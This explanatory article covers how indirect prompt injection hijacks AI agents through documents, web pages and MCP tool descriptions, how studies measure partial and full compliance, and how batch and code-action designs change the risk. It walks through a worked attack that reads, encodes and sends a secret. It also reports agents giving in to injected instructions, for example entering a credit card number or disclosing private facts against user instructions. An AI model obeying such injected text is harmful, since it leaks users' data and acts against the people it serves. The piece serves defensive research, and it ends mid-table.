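# Agent frameworks and injected instructions: when a hijacked agent complies partly and when it complies fully

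## What is an agent framework, and what happens inside it when an injected instruction arrives?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to carry out a task for a user. The model itself only takes in a sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of words, and produces more tokens one at a time, so it cannot open a file or send an email. To do these things, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function (say, `read_file`) and supplies its arguments (the path of the file). Ordinary software around the model then runs the function and returns the result as text.

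Many developers start from a framework, such as LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI. A framework is a library that builds the model's input, parses its output, runs the tools and passes the results on. A harness is the complete program around the model in a finished product. It includes the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), the tools and any steps where a person must approve an action. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that each have a harness.

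The terms for agent software are not settled. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, sorts LangChain's own packages into these three classes but concedes that the boundaries are murky. Anthropic uses "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. For security, the useful distinction is between a library, which leaves many decisions to the developer, and a product, whose vendor has already made them. An experiment "on LangChain" always tests one particular application built with LangChain, and the experimenters may have added checks that the library does not impose.

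### One round of the loop

An agent works in rounds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these rounds for Codex, and other agents follow much the same basic sequence.

The framework first assembles the input. For Codex, this is a list containing the definitions of the available tools, OpenAI's instructions, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run), the name of the working folder and finally the user's request. Each message has a role, which marks how much weight the model should give it. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The model reads the list and writes either a final answer or a tool call. If it writes a call, the parser, the part of the framework that reads the model's output, picks out the tool's name and arguments, and the executor runs the call. The framework then adds the call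 and its result to the list and sends the whole list to the model again.

Each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so anything added to the list stays there, at least until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version. The rounds end when the model writes an answer instead of a tool call. A single user request can involve hundreds of calls.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, put the round into two lines:

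*Tᵢ* = *M*(*Cᵢ*; 𝒯)

*Cᵢ₊₁* = *Cᵢ* ∪ exec(*Tᵢ*; *E*)

*Cᵢ* is the context, meaning everything the model receives as input in round *i*. 𝒯 is the set of available tools, *M* is the model, and *Tᵢ* is the tool or tools that the model selects. *E* is the environment of files, websites and accounts on which the executor acts. The security problem is in the second line, because whatever the environment returns joins the context, and the model uses that enlarged context to select its tools in the next round. An attacker who can write to some part of *E* can therefore add to *Cᵢ₊₁* and so influence the next choice of tools, without touching the model, the framework or the user's machine.

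### How outside text turns into a command

An injected instruction is text that an attacker places in material the agent reads, written so that the model treats it as a command. It can be in a document the agent retrieves or in any other tool result, such as a calendar entry or a web page. An attacker who controls what one tool returns can inject an instruction, but *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) points out that the instruction reaches the model only if the agent gets as far as calling that tool.

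A tool's description can also contain the injected instruction. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the application fetches the tool list, presents it to the model and forwards the model's calls.

Each entry in that list has a name, a free-text description and a schema for the arguments. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, inspected the code of eleven frameworks and found that every one passes the description to the model without checking its content. An attacker who publishes a server and gets somebody to install it can therefore put text in front of the model before the agent takes any action. The attacker can also put text in the argument descriptions and the server's responses.

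Harnesses add input channels of their own. Some of the twelve harnesses Li and colleagues examined load directory listings and recent commit messages from a code repository into the context, so even a folder name can carry text to the model.

Injected instructions matter because the model can't keep what it reads apart from what it must do. Telephone networks once had a similar flaw because voices and control signals shared a channel. Callers could whistle commands to the switch until the phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Databases have a similar protection, which lets a programmer mark a value as data so that the database engine never runs it as a command.

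Language models have no such fix, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, it sends the request and the CV as one prompt, so hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate arrives in the same form as the recruiter's own words. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says agents can be hijacked for the same reason, since their design generally combines trusted instructions and outside data in a single input.

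Roles are the nearest thing to a separate channel. Developers train models to prefer instructions in higher roles over anything in a tool's output, and this training can work very well. In tests of poisoned MCP tools that Shaikh and Montaruli ran in July 2026, agents using Claude Fable 5 sent a call that served the attacker, or contacted the attacker's server, in 2 of 465 scored runs, compared with 245 of 493 for agents using Amazon Nova Pro. But the training doesn't guarantee that a model will resist, and how well it works depends on the attack. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute devised new attacks against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of trials in which the agent completed the attacker's task rose from 11%, for the strongest existing attack, to 81%. That model is old, but the July 2026 attacks built on published techniques that may have been included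 in newer models' training. A low rate against known attacks is therefore weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts, which is why David C recommends that designers put their firm limits in the ordinary software outside the model.

### A report that contains an instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a project report. In the report, an attacker has placed an instruction with three steps: read a file that holds a secret, encode its contents, and send the result to an outside address. Encoding rewrites the secret in another notation so that neither a person glancing at it nor a simple filter recognises it.

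The example combines two experiments from *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). In one, a document to be summarised contained an instruction to open a protected file. In the other, the malicious request was to read a secret, encode it and write it into an output report. The example replaces writing with sending, so the secret leaves the user's control at the last step.

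In a post on its tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses the programmer Simon Willison's list of three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. An ordinary agent that can read local files and send email has all three as soon as it opens a report someone else wrote.

If the model chooses one action at a time and follows the attacker throughout, the run goes like this:

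| Round | What is new in the model's input | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool list and the user's request | A call to read the report |
| 2 | The report, with the instruction in it | A call to read the secret file |
| 3 | The secret | A call to encode it |
| 4 | The encoded secret | A call to send it |
| 5 | Confirmation that the message has gone | The summary that the user asked for |

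The user receives a good summary and may notice nothing wrong. The calls in rounds 2 to 4 are as well formed as the one in round 1, and each names a tool on the list. The parser can't distinguish calls prompted by the attacker's text from those prompted by the user's request, because nothing in a call records its origin. The model could stop the attack in round 2 by going straight to the summary. If it doesn't, what happens next depends on the software.

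### Where the framework decides

The developer and the framework decide what goes into the model's context, including the list of tools. A summary requires no tool for reading secrets or sending messages, but in the second experiment by Lazer and colleagues the agents had tools for reading, encoding and writing, although the task authorised only summarising. If the developer leaves a tool off the list, the model has no direct way to take that step. The framework, or harness, also sets the role under which the report's text enters the context, and may pass on all or only part of a tool's result. Mistakes here can give an attacker's text more authority. Li and colleagues showed that such text can get from a tool's output into a file that the harness later loads under a higher role.

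The framework also determines how many actions the model may commit to before it sees a result. In the table, the model sees each result before it chooses its next action. Other designs let it plan several actions in one output, which changes what an injected instruction can influence and when. Some frameworks, such as LangGraph, also let a developer limit the length of the loop in advance. With a limit of three calls, the agent in the example would stop with the secret encoded but unsent. This protection is fragile, because if the model encoded the secret itself while writing the message, the third call would send it.

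The executor then either dispatches the call or rejects it. In a separate test of file access by Lazer and colleagues, applications built on LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen checked where each requested path led and rejected any outside the permitted folder. Such a check would end the example in round 2 if the secret were outside that folder. A call can also fail by accident. Shaikh and Montaruli found that the executor in AG2, a community-run offshoot of AutoGen, rarely completed the outgoing call specified in a poisoned tool description, even though the model had written the call.

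Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. A sandbox that cuts the shell off from the network would therefore not stop an email tool on an MCP server from sending messages. Under the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients should also return a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This helps when the model has made an honest mistake, such as entering a wrong date, but it also lets a hijacked agent retry a failed call.

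The last step is approval. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but lets each application choose the form of the interaction. A common arrangement, described in the Model Context Protocol post, is to run a trusted tool without asking if it is labelled read-only, and to ask before running a destructive one. If an application asked only before sending, and not before reading, the agent in the example could collect the secret without approval, and the person would first learn of it in round 4.

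An approval step can stop an attack even when the model fully complies with the injected instruction. In another test by Lazer and colleagues, the LangChain agent adopted an injected instruction to list and then delete a directory, and the approval step interrupted it before any command reached the machine. But approval doesn't show the person where the request came from, as Shaikh and Montaruli note of one framework's confirmation step. In the example, the person would see an outgoing message full of unreadable characters in the middle of a task about a report.

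These decisions can stop an attack at different steps. An agent with no tool that can reach the secret file never gets the secret. If the framework requires approval only before sending, and approval is refused, the agent has already read and encoded the secret but does not send it. This is partial compliance, in which the agent completes at least one of the attacker's steps but does not achieve the attacker's goal. An experimenter who counts only stolen data would score both runs as failed attacks, while one who counts unauthorised access would score the second as a success. The question is whether changing what the model sees, how far it may commit itself, which calls run and who must approve them affects whether anyone comes to harm, or only how much of the attack the agent completes.

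## What counts as partial compliance, and how is it measured?

Two studies of one agent can report very different success rates and both be right, because an injected instruction passes through several stages and each study may count at a different one. In the example of the poisoned report, the stages are these:

| Stage | What happens in the example | Where an experimenter can see it |
|---|---|---|
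| Exposure | The attacker's text enters the model's context | The model's input |
| Adoption | The model's reasoning treats fetching the secret as part of the job | The model's written reasoning, if it writes any |
| Proposed call | The model writes a call to read the secret file | The model's output |
| Dispatched call | The executor runs the call | The executor's log |
| Side effect | The contents of the file come back to the model | Files, accounts and network traffic |
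| Finished goal | The attacker receives the secret | The attacker's mailbox or server |

Each of the attacker's three steps (reading, encoding and sending) has a proposal, a dispatch and a side effect, and in a multi-agent system each agent has its own set of these stages. Partial compliance begins when one of the attacker's steps takes effect. If the model writes the call but the executor rejects it, the model has attempted the step but the agent has not carried it out.

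Security researchers also divide whole attack campaigns into stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) includes stages such as persistence, where an attack survives into later sessions, and lateral movement, where it spreads to other systems. Two of the twelve incidents it lists for 2024 reached five stages. These stages measure how far an attacker has got into the victim's systems, so an agent can comply fully with one small instruction and advance the campaign by only one stage.

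### Where studies take the measurement

A simple count of failed attacks includes runs in which the agent never encountered the injected text and so couldn't have complied with it. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. They noticed that GPT-4o often never reached the page containing the injection, so they added a test that starts on that page. On 50 high-risk tasks, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 50% of tasks from the normal starting point and in 100% when the agent started on the page with the injection.

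Adoption is harder to score, because a model can discuss an injected instruction without obeying it. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 26,220 attacked runs from 19 models without added defences and had a language model judge each one. They instructed the judge to count a run only if the injected text influenced what the agent did or decided, not if the agent merely noticed, quoted or reasoned about it.

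Rashidi counts an attack as successful as soon as a chosen string appears in the arguments of an action call, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. An email call would count even if no email was sent. Shaikh and Montaruli saw the model on AG2 write outgoing calls that the executor rarely completed, so Rashidi's criterion would give a much higher success rate there than a count of messages received.

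Nguyen and colleagues also used automated checks to search each run for concrete effects, such as stolen files or altered credentials. The checks found them in 15.4% of runs on average, while the judge flagged 19.6%. The difference isn't a clean measure of partial compliance. If the judge marked an earlier stage and the checks a later one, the checks could never flag more runs than the judge, but for GPT-5.4 they flagged 19.6% and the judge only 12.6%. The single judge also tended to miss compromises that people saw when they labelled a sample of the runs. To measure partial compliance, an experimenter has to score the stages within each run, because the difference between the two averages also includes the errors of both methods.

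Failed attacks also need to be sorted by cause. In *INFUSE*, explicit refusals made up at most 1.0% of runs for any model, so most agents that did not comply never said so, and the outcome alone doesn't show whether they resisted the injected text, overlooked it or lacked the skill to follow it. To separate these cases, *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each attack on a web agent with a harmless task that needs the same clicks and form entries. An agent that doesn't carry out the attack but completes the harmless task counts as having defended itself. If it fails both, the case is dropped from the success rate.

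The prompt-injection tests also included pages with no injected text. The agent SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50.00% of these pages, and on 49.37% of pages with an injection. It might, for example, fill in a credit-card field on a course-selection form because the field was there. This benefits the attacker, but there was no injected instruction for the agent to comply with. A compliance rate therefore needs to be compared with how often the agent takes the same action on pages without an injection.

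Finally, studies calculate success rates from different totals. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition and divided the successful attacks by all the chats contestants opened, which gives 4.82% for tool-using agents. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) allows up to 64 attempts on each task and counts the task as a successful attack if any attempt works, which gives rates from 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95.41% for Kimi K2. Those attempts adapt to the agent, but repetition alone would raise the rate a great deal. An attack with a 2.5% chance of working per attempt has an 80% chance of working at least once in 64 independent attempts.

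### A chain of steps

A simple model shows how much the choice of stage can matter. Suppose the attack has *n* steps in a fixed order, and let *qᵢ* be the chance that the agent takes step *i* once it has taken all the earlier ones. Then:

*P*(any compliance) = *q*₁

*P*(full compliance) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*

*P*(partial compliance) = *P*(any compliance) − *P*(full compliance)

The figures in this comparison are invented. One agent uses step-by-step tool calling, choosing one action at a time as in the example, and takes the attacker's three steps with chances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The other uses batch planning, where the model commits to several actions in one output. It has a 0.4 chance of accepting all three steps and otherwise takes none.

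| | Secret read | Secret encoded | Secret sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Batch | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The step-by-step agent complies fully in 21% of runs and partly in 39%: in 18% it stops after reading the secret, and in 21% after encoding it. The batch agent complies fully in 40% of runs and never partly. The batch agent therefore looks safer if an experimenter counts unauthorised reading (40% of runs against 60%), but less safe if they count stolen secrets (40% against 21%). Neither count measures how much harm each stage does.

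The multiplication is exact, since each *qᵢ* already takes the earlier steps into account, but the numbers are assumed. The model doesn't require the batch figure to fall between 0.21 and 0.60. At 0.2 the batch agent would be safer by every measure, and at 0.7 it would be more dangerous by every measure, so only an experiment can settle the comparison. The example also assumes that every agent reads the injected text and that the executor runs an accepted batch without errors. If the second of three calls failed and the third depended on it, the batch agent would also comply partly.

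A single probability for each step also doesn't show whether results vary between runs of the same injection or between different injections. A probability of 0.6 may mean that every injection works six times in ten, or that six in ten injections always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who can find out which injections work can succeed at that step every time.

*qᵢ* can also change when an agent retries a task. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which Skyvern 1.0, a web agent, had to complete a job application form that asked for a credit card number at the end. The agent first refused to fill in the field because doing so was risky. It then failed to notice that it had submitted the form successfully, so it kept repeating the task. On later attempts it dismissed the field as irrelevant, then treated it as necessary, and finally entered the number. Instructions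 not to give out sensitive information were in its prompt throughout.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measures a real two-step chain, reporting how often four models obtained private data for an attacker and how often they then sent it, in 128 test cases. Qwen3.5-27B obtained the data in 62.5% of cases and sent it in 60.2%, so *q*₂ was about 0.96. The rates were 25.0% and 22.7% for GLM-5.1, and 100% and 89.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so *q*₂ was about 0.9 for both. Only MiniMax-M2.7 often obtained the data without sending it, with rates of 75.0% and 44.5% and a *q*₂ of about 0.59. For the other three models, whether the attack succeeded depended mostly on whether the agent took the first step.

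### WASP and "security by incompetence"

*WASP*, a test suite for web agents that Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues published in 2025, made the gap between partial and full compliance visible. It runs on working copies of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can do only what an ordinary visitor can, such as opening an issue (a report of a problem) or writing a comment. The user asks the agent for something small, such as a thumbs-up on an issue. The 21 attacker goals are more serious, and include deleting the user's project, making the attacker one of its owners and changing the email address on the user's account. Combining each goal with two user tasks and two ways of delivering the instruction gives 84 tests.

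Each run received two scores. For the intermediate rate, GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. For the end-to-end rate, a fixed rule checked whether the site had ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

| Model | Software around the model | Diverted | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena, text only | 32.1% | 1.2% |
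| GPT-4o-mini | VisualWebArena, text only | 34.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Tool-calling loop | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | Anthropic's computer-use demo | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's computer-use demo | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | Tool-calling loop, developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | Tool-calling loop, system message | 85.7% | 16.7% |

These are the rates without an added warning in the system prompt. The two o1 rows differ in the role of the message that described what the agent could do.

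To see why so few diverted agents finished, the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task and all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the runs, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Some agents then went back to the user's task. Others clicked on irrelevant parts of the page while still pursuing the attacker's goal in their written reasoning. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence", because the agents had little resistance to the instruction but weren't good enough at using websites to carry it out. The o1 agent, which was more capable, completed more attacks than any other.

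The choice of measure can change a conclusion about software, as the two o1 rows show. Moving the description from the system message to the developer message cut diversions by 27 percentage points but completed attacks by only about one run in 84. A developer who tracked only completed attacks would therefore see almost no improvement. For GPT-4o-mini, the tool-calling loop had more diversions than VisualWebArena but fewer completed attacks. However, the agent also completed only 29.8% of users' own tasks with that loop, compared with 75.0% with VisualWebArena, so it may have completed no attacks because it struggled to finish tasks of any kind.

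The difference between the two columns is an upper estimate of partial compliance, because a judge may call an agent diverted based on its reasoning, before any of the attacker's steps has taken effect. The test also doesn't ensure that the agent sees the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could complete one of the user tasks, posting a predetermined comment on an issue, without reading the description that contained the injection. In the paper's stronger version, the comment depends on what the description says.

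Later researchers who use the benchmark have to choose whether to count diverted agents or completed attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts every diverted agent as a successful attack, even if the attacker's goal fails, and reports that its defence blocked all attacks by that measure. This is a stricter test of a defence. If no agent is diverted, none can finish the attack, but a count of zero completed attacks doesn't show how far the agents went.

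### Newer agents finish more of what they start

Security by incompetence, where an agent follows an injected instruction but lacks the skill to finish the attack, lasts only until the agent becomes capable enough. Liao and colleagues recorded how often desktop agents attempted and completed the attacker's task. GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the tasks and completed 66.2%. Task length mattered, as the chain model would predict. For injections in forum posts, GPT-4o attempted 95.2% and completed 90.5% of the tasks that involved tampering with the user's system, which could take a single command. It attempted 88.3% of the tasks that involved stealing a file and publishing it on the forum, but completed none.

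The same researchers then examined newer Claude models on 50 tasks from the normal starting point and sorted the outcomes by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried and failed to complete the attack in 7 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 1 of 46 valid tasks and completed the attack in 38 (83%). Claude Opus 4.6 detected the injection in 25 tasks and completed the attack in the other 25. In this small sample, partial compliance through lack of skill had disappeared by Opus 4.6.

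*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests coding agents that act on the physical world, finds a similar effect within a single model. GPT-6 Astra carried out 72.22% of harmful tasks at low reasoning effort and 94.29% at high effort. These rates include tasks where the user asks for harm. For injected instructions alone, the success rate stayed between 81.82% and 90.91% across all models and effort levels, so extra reasoning could make less difference.

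Once an agent has adopted the attacker's plan, the last stage, in which the harness turns the plan into clicks and typing, usually does little to stop it. Wu and colleagues examined the stage at which six web harnesses stopped attacks that came from web pages. Of the attacks that reached the last stage, four harnesses stopped none and the other two stopped 1.6% and 4.1%. Each click looks ordinary by itself, and its purpose is clear only from the whole plan.

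Some recent models are harder to hijack when the attack has to change the state of an application. In *BrowseSafe++*, such attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 7.90% of tasks, compared with 40.57% for attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 28.52% and 81.43%. Kimi K2's were much closer, at 91.41% and 97.00%. The two kinds of attack have different goals, so these gaps don't show agents stopping midway through an attack. But a benchmark that tests for wrong answers can make a model look far easier to hijack than one that tests for deletions and payments. An attack on an answer also needs no tool call to succeed, which leaves no room for partial compliance.

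### Success, failure and hesitation inside one model

An agent can comply partly because it lacks skill, but it may also hesitate over whether to obey. In *IterInject*, Chen and colleagues look for signs of this hesitation inside a model. They grouped 90 attacks on Qwen3.5-27B, whose internal values are open to inspection, by benchmark score. A score of at least 0.9 counted as success (28 cases), from 0.5 up to 0.9 as partial (30) and below 0.5 as failure (32).

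They measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities just after it had read the tool result containing the injection. Entropy is *H* = −Σ *pᵥ* log *pᵥ*, where *pᵥ* is the probability the model assigns to token *v* in its vocabulary. It is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when the probability is spread over many. Entropy was low both when the injection succeeded and when it failed, and markedly higher when the model complied partly. This suggests a sharp decision between obeying and not obeying, with the partial cases near the boundary.

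Chen and colleagues think the decision depends on the model's attention to the injected text, meaning how heavily it weighs those tokens when it computes the next one. When they blocked that attention in a band of middle-to-late layers, 9 of the 28 successful attacks no longer produced the malicious call. Blocking it in earlier layers stopped 4, and blocking it in the last layers stopped 3. The middle-to-late band therefore contributes, but about two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded when attention there was blocked.

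A further test fits the idea of a boundary less well. If partial cases were the closest to compliance, a small increase in attention to the injected text should make them comply first. The two weakest increases produced the malicious call in 1 and 2 of the 30 partial cases, but in 5 and 7 of the 32 failed cases. Even at the strongest setting, 47% of the failed cases changed, compared with 40% of the partial ones. High entropy shows that the model was uncertain about its next token, which may not be the same as being close to complying.

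The analysis covers one model with extended reasoning switched off and measures only one point in each run. A step-by-step agent makes a new decision after every tool result, so its confidence could drop between reading the secret and deciding whether to send it.

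## What changes when an agent plans several actions at once instead of calling tools one at a time?

Agent designs differ in how many of the attacker's steps a single model output can trigger. With step-by-step tool calling, the model outputs one call at a time, while with batch planning it can output several, which the framework then runs without calling the model again. With a code action, the model writes a short program that calls the tools. The same injected instruction may therefore require the model to comply three times in one agent and only once in another, even if both agents use the same model and tools.

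### The poisoned report in three designs

After a step-by-step agent opens the poisoned report, the model decides separately whether to read the secret file, encode its contents and send the result. At the first decision, it has seen only the user's request and the report. At the second, it has also seen the secret, and may recognise a password or a private key. At the third, it has an encoded secret and a stranger's address in its context, and the user asked for neither. The model has more evidence that something is wrong at each decision, and it can still prevent the leak at any point before it writes the last call.

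An injected instruction can't add steps to a batch of actions that the model wrote before reading it. If the user had asked for summaries of five reports, the agent could open all five in one batch, and an instruction in the first report couldn't stop it from opening the others. But the model would then receive all five texts together, and the instruction could influence whatever it wrote next. Only a fixed plan that outside text can never change would prevent this.

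Suppose the agent has read the poisoned report and accepts the instruction. It can put all three steps into one batch only if the framework can pass a result from one call to the next. Otherwise, the model has to write every argument before any call runs, so it can't include a secret it hasn't read. The attack then needs at least two more outputs from the model, one to read the file and one to send its contents. The model might encode the contents itself as it writes the message.

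*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a "program mode" that removes this obstacle. In this mode, an argument can refer to the result of an earlier call in the same output. In the example, call 1 would read the file, call 2 would encode the result of call 1, and call 3 would send the result of call 2. The executor uses the references to run the calls in order of dependency, fills in the real values and returns one result per call. The model has then approved sending a secret it has never seen. It sees the file's contents in the next round, when it can still warn the user but can't recall the message.

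A reference in program mode can only pick out part of an earlier result, so the agent would need a tool to do the encoding. Code actions don't have this limit. In CodeAct, which Kovalenko and Redchych compare with their own system, the model acts by writing Python, which can do the encoding itself, so removing the encoding tool would not remove that step. The program can also contain conditions and loops. If the secret file isn't in the expected folder, the program can look in the next one, whereas a step-by-step agent would have to return to the model with an error. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), commands and scripts pack many small steps into one operation, which is often more efficient and easier to log, but a mistake can do more damage because the operation may carry wider authority.

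Code actions also change what the model sees. Dunkel (2026) presents *DADL*, a format for describing a company's tools, with examples of short scripts that call several tools. One script fetches a list of devices and a list of their current statuses, then joins them. The separate lists stay in the script's variables, and the model receives only the combined list. People write these scripts in advance, so an injected instruction can't change their steps, but a script that a model writes during a run can also keep intermediate results out of what the model sees.

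This can help or harm the user. Another of Dunkel's scripts cuts each search result from about 2 kilobytes to about 200 bytes by dropping fields the model doesn't need, which also removes any hostile text in those fields. But in the example, the model couldn't recognise the secret as something to protect, because it would never see what its script had collected.

| Design | What the model has seen when it approves sending | Outputs needed after the agent reads the report |
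|---|---|---|
| Step by step | The report, the secret and the encoded secret | 3 |
| Batch of independent calls | The report and the secret | At least 2 |
| Batch with references between calls | The report | 1 |
| Code action | The report | 1 |

The software can still check each call when the model makes fewer decisions. Dunkel's runtime denies scripts direct access to files and the network, so they have to use the listed tools, and it logs every call. An executor with that much control could reject the call that reads the secret, even though the model approved the whole script at once.

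### Two meanings of "atomic"

Developers call an action atomic when the agent can't divide it further, such as one click or one tool call. In databases, the word describes a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. If an atomic bank transfer withdraws money from one account but fails to add it to the other, the database undoes the withdrawal.

The model approves a batch as a unit, but the executor usually runs the calls separately, so some can succeed while others fail. If the mail server rejects the last call in the example, the agent has still read and encoded the secret, so it has complied partly. The same can happen with a code action, even though the whole program is one step for the model. Dunkel's runtime stops a script after a time limit (30 seconds by default, 120 at most), but this doesn't undo the calls the script has already made.

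A framework could try to make batches atomic, as in a database, so that if one call failed, none would take effect. That would turn some cases of partial compliance into no compliance, but it can't work for every action. Kovalenko and Redchych classify sending an email as destructive, like deleting data, because the sender can't take back what the recipients have read. The executor would therefore have to hold the email until every other call had succeeded. It also couldn't undo reading a secret once the contents had entered the model's context. An atomic batch would still carry out the whole attack if every call succeeded.

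### More chances to stop, and more chances to start

An agent that calls tools one at a time can reconsider after every result, but the injected text stays in its context, so the model reads it again each time it writes an output. An agent that ignores the instruction in one round may follow it in the next, as the web agent Skyvern eventually did with the credit card field. An agent that plans several actions at once writes fewer outputs, so it has fewer chances to follow the instruction.

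A rough calculation shows when each argument wins. Let *r* be the number of outputs the model writes with the injected text in its context, and *p* the chance that any one of them starts the attack. Then:

*P*(attack starts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ

If the chance *p* that the attack starts at any one output is 0.05 (an invented figure), and the user's task needs ten more outputs step by step but only three in batches, the attack starts in about 40% of step-by-step runs and 14% of batch runs. Once the attack starts, the batch agent always completes it, assuming that no call fails. The step-by-step agent has to continue twice to finish a three-step attack. If it continues with probability *c* each time, it completes the attack in about 0.40 × *c*² of runs, which exceeds 14% when *c* is above about 0.6. In *IterInject*, three of the four models went on from obtaining private data to sending it at rates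 well above 0.6.

However, batches may not reduce the number of outputs that much. For a model that Kovalenko and Redchych had trained to use program mode, batches cut the number of model calls by only 25%. With seven or eight outputs instead of ten, *c* would have to be about 0.9 before the step-by-step agent completed more attacks. In the running example, the user's task needs only one more output after the report, the summary, so the batch agent has no advantage from reading the injected text less often. The step-by-step agent also has two extra chances to stop.

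The calculation assumes that each reading is an independent chance and that a model is as willing to approve a whole batch as a single step. It also ignores attacks that start too late to finish. The real values could differ considerably, but the calculation suggests that step-by-step calling helps most on short tasks and that its advantage could disappear on long ones.

### When the agent never reaches the injected text

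A step-by-step agent can also stop calling tools once it has an answer, so it may never read the injected text. Rashidi measured this effect with 20 tasks in LangGraph, each designed around three tools in a fixed order. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when the instruction was in the first tool's result, in 4 when it was in the second, and in 2 when it was in the third. No attack succeeded from a fourth or fifth result.

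Most of the decline came from agents that finished early. The agent reached the instruction in 18 runs when it was in the first result, but in only 7 when it was in the second. In one task, the user asked what meetings were scheduled for the week. The agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contact list, where the instruction was.

A batch agent that committed to all three calls at the start would have opened the contact list anyway. Rashidi didn't test batches, but this suggests that batch planning can expose an agent to outside text that a step-by-step agent would never read. The difference disappears when the user's task depends on the poisoned document, as in the running example. In three of Rashidi's four file-theft scenarios, the attack succeeded from the second result, because the agent had to open a file to do its work.

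Agents that reached the instruction were also less likely to follow it when it came later. They followed it in 12 of 18 runs at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second, 2 of 7 at the third and none of 5 after that. Rashidi suggests that earlier, harmless results may give the agent a clear sense of its task, which makes a late instruction look irrelevant. But the model may also have been more committed to the user's goal in tasks that needed more calls, and there were too few runs to tell which explanation is right.

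The scoring doesn't show how many of these agents complied partly, because an agent that called the tool the attacker wanted but entered a different address would count as having resisted. Results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the instruction, but in 9 of the 20 runs where the first result contained the instruction, it answered without calling any tool.

Limiting the number of rounds made almost no difference. With limits of three, five and seven rounds, attacks through the first result succeeded in 12, 12 and 13 of 20 runs, since they needed only one tool result and one further call. A limit on rounds would be even weaker against a batch agent, which can fit a longer attack into one round. Dunkel's runtime limits the number of calls within each script, so an agent can't get around the limit by putting more steps into one output.

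### Does the model use its extra chances?

An extra decision protects the user only if the model recognises what is at stake. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this without injected instructions. Agents learned a private fact about the user, such as trade union membership, on one website and then did a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose personal details, and the second site offered both options that revealed the fact and a general option that did not. Agents that knew the fact revealed it through their choice in 61.1% of sessions. In sessions where the agent had written in its memory that it must not share the fact, it still revealed it 56.7% of the time.

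These agents had the relevant instruction, a safe alternative and a separate decision to make, but most still disclosed the fact. They may not have seen that choosing an option on a form could reveal anything. Sending a secret to an unknown address, as in the running example, is a more obvious disclosure, so the rates there may be different. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model will stop whenever it has the chance.

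Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, compared how three kinds of agent loop respond to an attack. In ReAct, the model writes a thought, takes one action and reads the result before it continues. In Reflexion, it drafts a plan, criticises it and drafts it again. In Tree of Thoughts, it drafts several plans and chooses the best. Attacks succeeded less often against ReAct, the only step-by-step loop:

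| Loop | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27 of 54 | 50.0% | 37.0–63.0% |
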